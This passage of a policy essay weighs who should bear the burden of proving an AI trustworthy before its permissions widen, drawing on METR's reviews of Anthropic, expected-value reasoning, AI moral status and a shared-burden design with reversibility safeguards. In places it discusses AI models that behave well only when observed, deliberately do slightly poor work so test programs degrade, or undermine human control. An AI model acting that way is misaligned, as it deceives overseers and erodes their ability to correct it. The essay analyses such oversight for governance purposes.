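A developer also has an interest in the answer. Anthropic has filed to sell shares to the public. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports an exchange about the company's conduct between Amodei and the AI-safety advocate Nathan Calvin. Calvin complained, among other things, that Anthropic had written to Congress blaming the security incidents on the misconfigured test and denying that they were evidence of misaligned goals. The company later backed away from the letter, and Amodei agreed it could have handled this better. He also listed decisions that had cost Anthropic money, including strict safeguards against biological weapons and the delayed release of a model.

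Those decisions are evidence of good faith. But Amodei argued in the same reply that Anthropic influences other companies far more by example if it is at the frontier. A company that believes this has a motive to conclude that its models are safe, even if it does not care about profit, because stopping would defeat its purpose.

The restricting authority could bear the burden instead. It would then have to prove that a model is untrustworthy, which present methods often cannot do either, and it would start with less information than the developer. A model that behaved well whenever it was observed would get every permission its developer requested. But an authority with no burden at all may never finish its review, because it gets the blame for a disaster and little credit for a useful permission. The FDA, which had similar incentives, held the second cyclamate petition for at least 17 years.

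An outside evaluator has less to gain from either answer, but it can see only what others show it. METR based its October review solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part. Anthropic used neither power, and METR changed none of its conclusions. Examples missing from the public version led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

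METR later got much more access for a study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other AI developers move faster.

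In September Amodei committed Anthropic to giving embedded evaluators such as METR continuing access like that of employees. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one, because it has too few staff and Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works in a shared building that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties could not legally audit a company.

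This is a good objection to relying on METR as a regulator, but a weaker one to using it as a witness, since METR has publicly criticised Anthropic's methods and disagreed with it about the research threshold. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), written by a METR researcher, offers a partial answer to doubts about independence. If evaluators publish the evidence behind their conclusions, other scientists can judge whether the evaluators were competent or too friendly, although the redactions limit how well they can do this.

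An evaluator cannot really bear the burden of persuasion, because it loses nothing if the reviewer remains in doubt. Of the other parties, the developer is the best choice for most decisions to widen an AI's permissions, because it has the best access to the evidence and the burden gives it a reason to look for it. But this assumes that the developer of a trustworthy AI could meet the burden.

### A condition that nobody can meet

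The main objection to requiring proof runs as follows:

1. The restriction ends only if somebody proves that the AI is trustworthy.
2. With present methods, nobody can prove this about a highly capable AI, even if it is true.
3. The rule does nothing to produce better methods.
4. So the restriction continues indefinitely, whether the AI is trustworthy or not.

A restriction that would treat every possible AI alike, whatever its character, may look temporary but is permanent in effect, because no evidence about an AI's character could get it lifted. Anyone who wants a permanent ban should defend it as one, rather than as a pause until more is known.

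The second premise holds only for a strong kind of proof. METR was able to agree that the risk from existing models was low, so a reviewer can sometimes be satisfied that a model poses little danger without being satisfied that it is trustworthy. As models become more capable, the premise becomes more plausible and wider permissions become more valuable. Cotra's description of the field supports the premise. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI might try to undermine human control, and when a model scores well on an alignment test, it is hard to tell whether training merely taught it to do well on such tests.

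The third premise is the most doubtful. A developer that wants permission has a reason to invent better methods, and tools for reading models' internal activity are improving. But a developer that expects the research to fail may give up, like the applicants Kaplow describes. Monitorability is also declining, so waiting may make the problem harder. A defender of the rule would have to show that somebody is likely to do the research, because placing the burden on the developer does not guarantee it.

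Defenders can accept all of this and reply that people can lift a restriction next year if keeping it was a mistake, but may never regain control if they wrongly hand it to an AI more capable than they are. Hastings-Woodhouse makes this point about loss of control and doubts that developers can safely solve the problem by trial and error.

Suppose there is a 1% chance that widening an AI's permissions would cause a disaster 1,000 times as bad as losing one year of the benefits. The expected loss from widening them now is 0.01 × 1,000, or ten years of benefits. Each year of waiting loses roughly one year of benefits, so waiting is worthwhile if research will settle the question within about ten years. If the research will take 50 years, or if nobody is doing it, waiting loses more than it saves.

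The result depends heavily on the size of the disaster. If the disaster is a million times as bad as a lost year, the same calculation justifies waiting 10,000 years, and people who fear human extinction may think even that ratio is too low. There is also no good way to estimate the 1%. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, note that risk estimates for rare or novel catastrophes often give a very wide plausible range and no clear line.

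Delay also causes harm that nobody can reverse. If an AI working with fewer interruptions would have found a treatment two years sooner, ending the restriction later does not help the patients who died in those two years. Delay can shift development to less careful companies or countries. These harms are usually smaller when the restriction is a requirement for human approval, because the AI can still do the work while a person checks it. They grow as models get faster, since one engineer can review only a limited number of changes a day.

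Irreversibility is a stronger reason to restrict some permissions than others. If an AI deletes the wrong draft, an engineer can restore it from a backup, but an AI that trains its own successor without supervision may pass on a fault that nobody finds. Anthropic's August report already separates reversible from irreversible threats when it assesses use inside the company, and a burden of proof could make the same distinction.

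### Does an AI have a claim to liberty?

When a tribunal wrongly detains a patient, it wrongs the patient, regardless of what anyone else loses. People disagree about whether an unwarranted restriction could wrong an AI in the same way.

On one view, an AI has no claim to be left alone, because it is a product, like a sweetener or a reactor. The liberty at stake belongs to the company that wants to run the AI and the customers who want to use it. Mill's reason for letting society regulate trade applies with more force here, because software that acts unsupervised on shared networks affects other people more than most sales do. People who hold this view would count wrongful restriction as a loss of money, time and useful work, which may still be large.

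On the other view, an AI might have interests that matter for its own sake. Anthropic says in the constitution that it is deeply uncertain about Claude's moral status and takes the question seriously. If an AI can be wronged, restricting a trustworthy one forever because nobody could verify that it was trustworthy resembles Louisiana's treatment of Terry Foucha, whom the state kept in hospital because a doctor would not certify that he was harmless. The authority would owe the AI a justification for the restriction, and would have to justify it again as time passed.

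Even if the second view is right, an AI with moral status might have no right to most of the permissions in dispute. They are like a licence to operate on patients or permission to enter somebody else's computer, which even a person with a full right to liberty must obtain. The AI would have a stronger claim against treatment such as confinement that made it suffer, if it can suffer. Its own acceptance of the restriction cannot settle the matter, since its developer trained it to accept oversight.

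Both views allow the authority to restrict an AI while there is a real danger. They differ on how bad a wrongful restriction is, and so on how soon the authority should have to give reasons. Requiring the authority to justify the restriction periodically would modestly allow for the possibility that the second view is right, and it has other advantages even if the first is right.

### A divided burden

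The developer and the authority can share the burden. For example, an authority could require human approval for everything an AI agent does inside the company that built it. The developer could then win exemptions one at a time, and the authority would have to justify the approval requirements that remain.

Suppose the developer asks to let the agent install changes to internal test programs without an engineer's approval. The agent would have no access to security systems or to the programs that train new models. The developer has to prove that serious failures within this permission would be rare enough, and easy enough to repair, for the permission to be worth granting, but it does not have to prove that the agent is trustworthy.

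The agent makes 4,000 changes a month, and engineers spend 500 hours checking them. If a serious failure takes 2,000 hours to repair, letting the agent work unchecked saves time only if it fails less than once every four months, or once per 16,000 changes. By the rule of three, the developer would need 48,000 supervised changes without a serious failure to show this, which would take a year. If the developer first builds a system that can undo any change within a day, and repairing a failure then takes only 200 hours, unchecked work saves time at up to 2.5 failures a month, or one per 1,600 changes. Showing that would take 4,800 changes without a serious failure, or about five weeks.

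The agent may behave differently once engineers stop checking, so the clean record is weaker evidence than these figures suggest. The developer should therefore beat the limit by a margin, as Raman and colleagues recommend for risk thresholds generally, and engineers should keep checking a random sample. The ability to undo changes matters more than either, because it limits the damage whatever the agent's motives are, and outsiders can test it without knowing those motives. The developer can therefore meet a narrow burden of proof even though nobody could meet the general one.

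The authority has two duties in return. It must pay for research into verifying AI systems, perhaps through a levy on developers, so that they fund the work without choosing who does it. Cotra argues that the field needs more evidence far more than it needs checks on companies' existing claims, most of which are too vague to check. The authority must also justify the remaining restriction by a fixed date. To do so, it would report what the research found, show that a credible danger remains, and specify what evidence would be enough to lift the restriction. It would not have to prove that the AI is dangerous, since it probably could not. International trade law already puts similar duties on governments that ban imports provisionally.

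The effect of a missed deadline should depend on whether the AI's work can be undone. If it can, and the authority fails to justify the restriction in time, the restriction should end. If the damage could be permanent, ending the restriction automatically would be reckless, because a missed deadline does not make the AI safer. The decision should then pass to a court or another body that can order the research and replace the officials' judgment with its own.

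Finally, a failure restores the restriction at once, without a hearing. The rule must define a failure in advance and specify how the developer can reapply. Otherwise, the agent could end up like the people on IPP licences who were recalled without a new offence and then had to satisfy the Parole Board from the beginning. A new model would also have to qualify again, except where the developer's evidence does not depend on the model, such as the evidence about undoing changes.

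| Part of the design | Who must do what | If nobody does |
|---|---|---|
| Limited permission | The developer shows that failures would be rare and repairable | Engineers keep approving each change |
| Research | The authority funds work on verification and publishes the results | The authority cannot justify renewal |
| Renewal, where damage is repairable | The authority shows a credible remaining danger by the deadline | The restriction ends |
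| Renewal, where damage may be permanent | The authority shows the same | Another body decides, and the restriction stays meanwhile |
| Failure | The developer reports it, and the restriction returns | The permission continues |

The date for renewal should come fairly often, because assessments are published some time after the period they cover. Anthropic's pilot report, published in late October 2025, described the risks of that summer. METR's two reviews of the August 2026 report appeared in October and November and covered the models from July. In its June 2026 progress report, METR concludes that periodic assessment of a whole company looks much more promising for misalignment than assessment of one model at its public release. A yearly deadline would fit this approach, with emergency powers available between renewals.

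**Racing.** A developer that waits five weeks for a permission may lose ground to a competitor that does not wait. This loss is smaller under the design than under a general ban, because useful permissions can start early, but the design works properly only if the same rule covers the main competitors. A common assessment is at least possible. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in a pilot for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), though voluntarily and with nothing depending on the result. No domestic authority could impose the rule on companies abroad.

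Competition also leads developers to disclose less evidence, as Anthropic's redactions show. A developer should be free to keep trade secrets from its rivals but not from the reviewer, and anything it withholds from the reviewer should count as unproved.

The authority may come to share the interests of the companies it supervises, particularly if its experts expect to work for them. It could then accept weak evidence or deliberately miss deadlines so that restrictions lapse. Officials who want a permanent ban could instead describe a remote danger as credible every year. Published research makes both abuses easier to notice, as would letting the authority choose and pay the evaluators. That change would also answer Gyges's complaint about revocable access, but not the one about social ties, because few people have the necessary skills and many of them know one another.

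The design depends on people noticing failures. The January incident went unnoticed for about seven months, during which an automatic rule would not have restored any restrictions. Developers also have a reason not to look for failures, since they lose the permission if they report one. The penalty for hiding a failure would have to be much heavier than losing the permission, and outside evaluators would need to search the records themselves.

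Some harms would not appear as failures. Anthropic's August report considers the possibility of a model deliberately doing slightly poor work across many tasks. Each change to the test programs might pass inspection while the programs gradually became worse at detecting problems. Many small permissions could also add up to a large one, so the authority would have to consider them together as well as individually.

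The research may also fail. The authority could spend the money, publish everything and still be unable to tell a trustworthy AI from one that only behaves well under observation. It could then, in good faith, renew the restriction on the most dangerous permissions every year for decades. For those permissions, the design is still open to the objection about conditions that nobody can meet. The authority would have to admit each year that it still did not know, and a legislature that found this unacceptable could take the risk or make the ban permanent.
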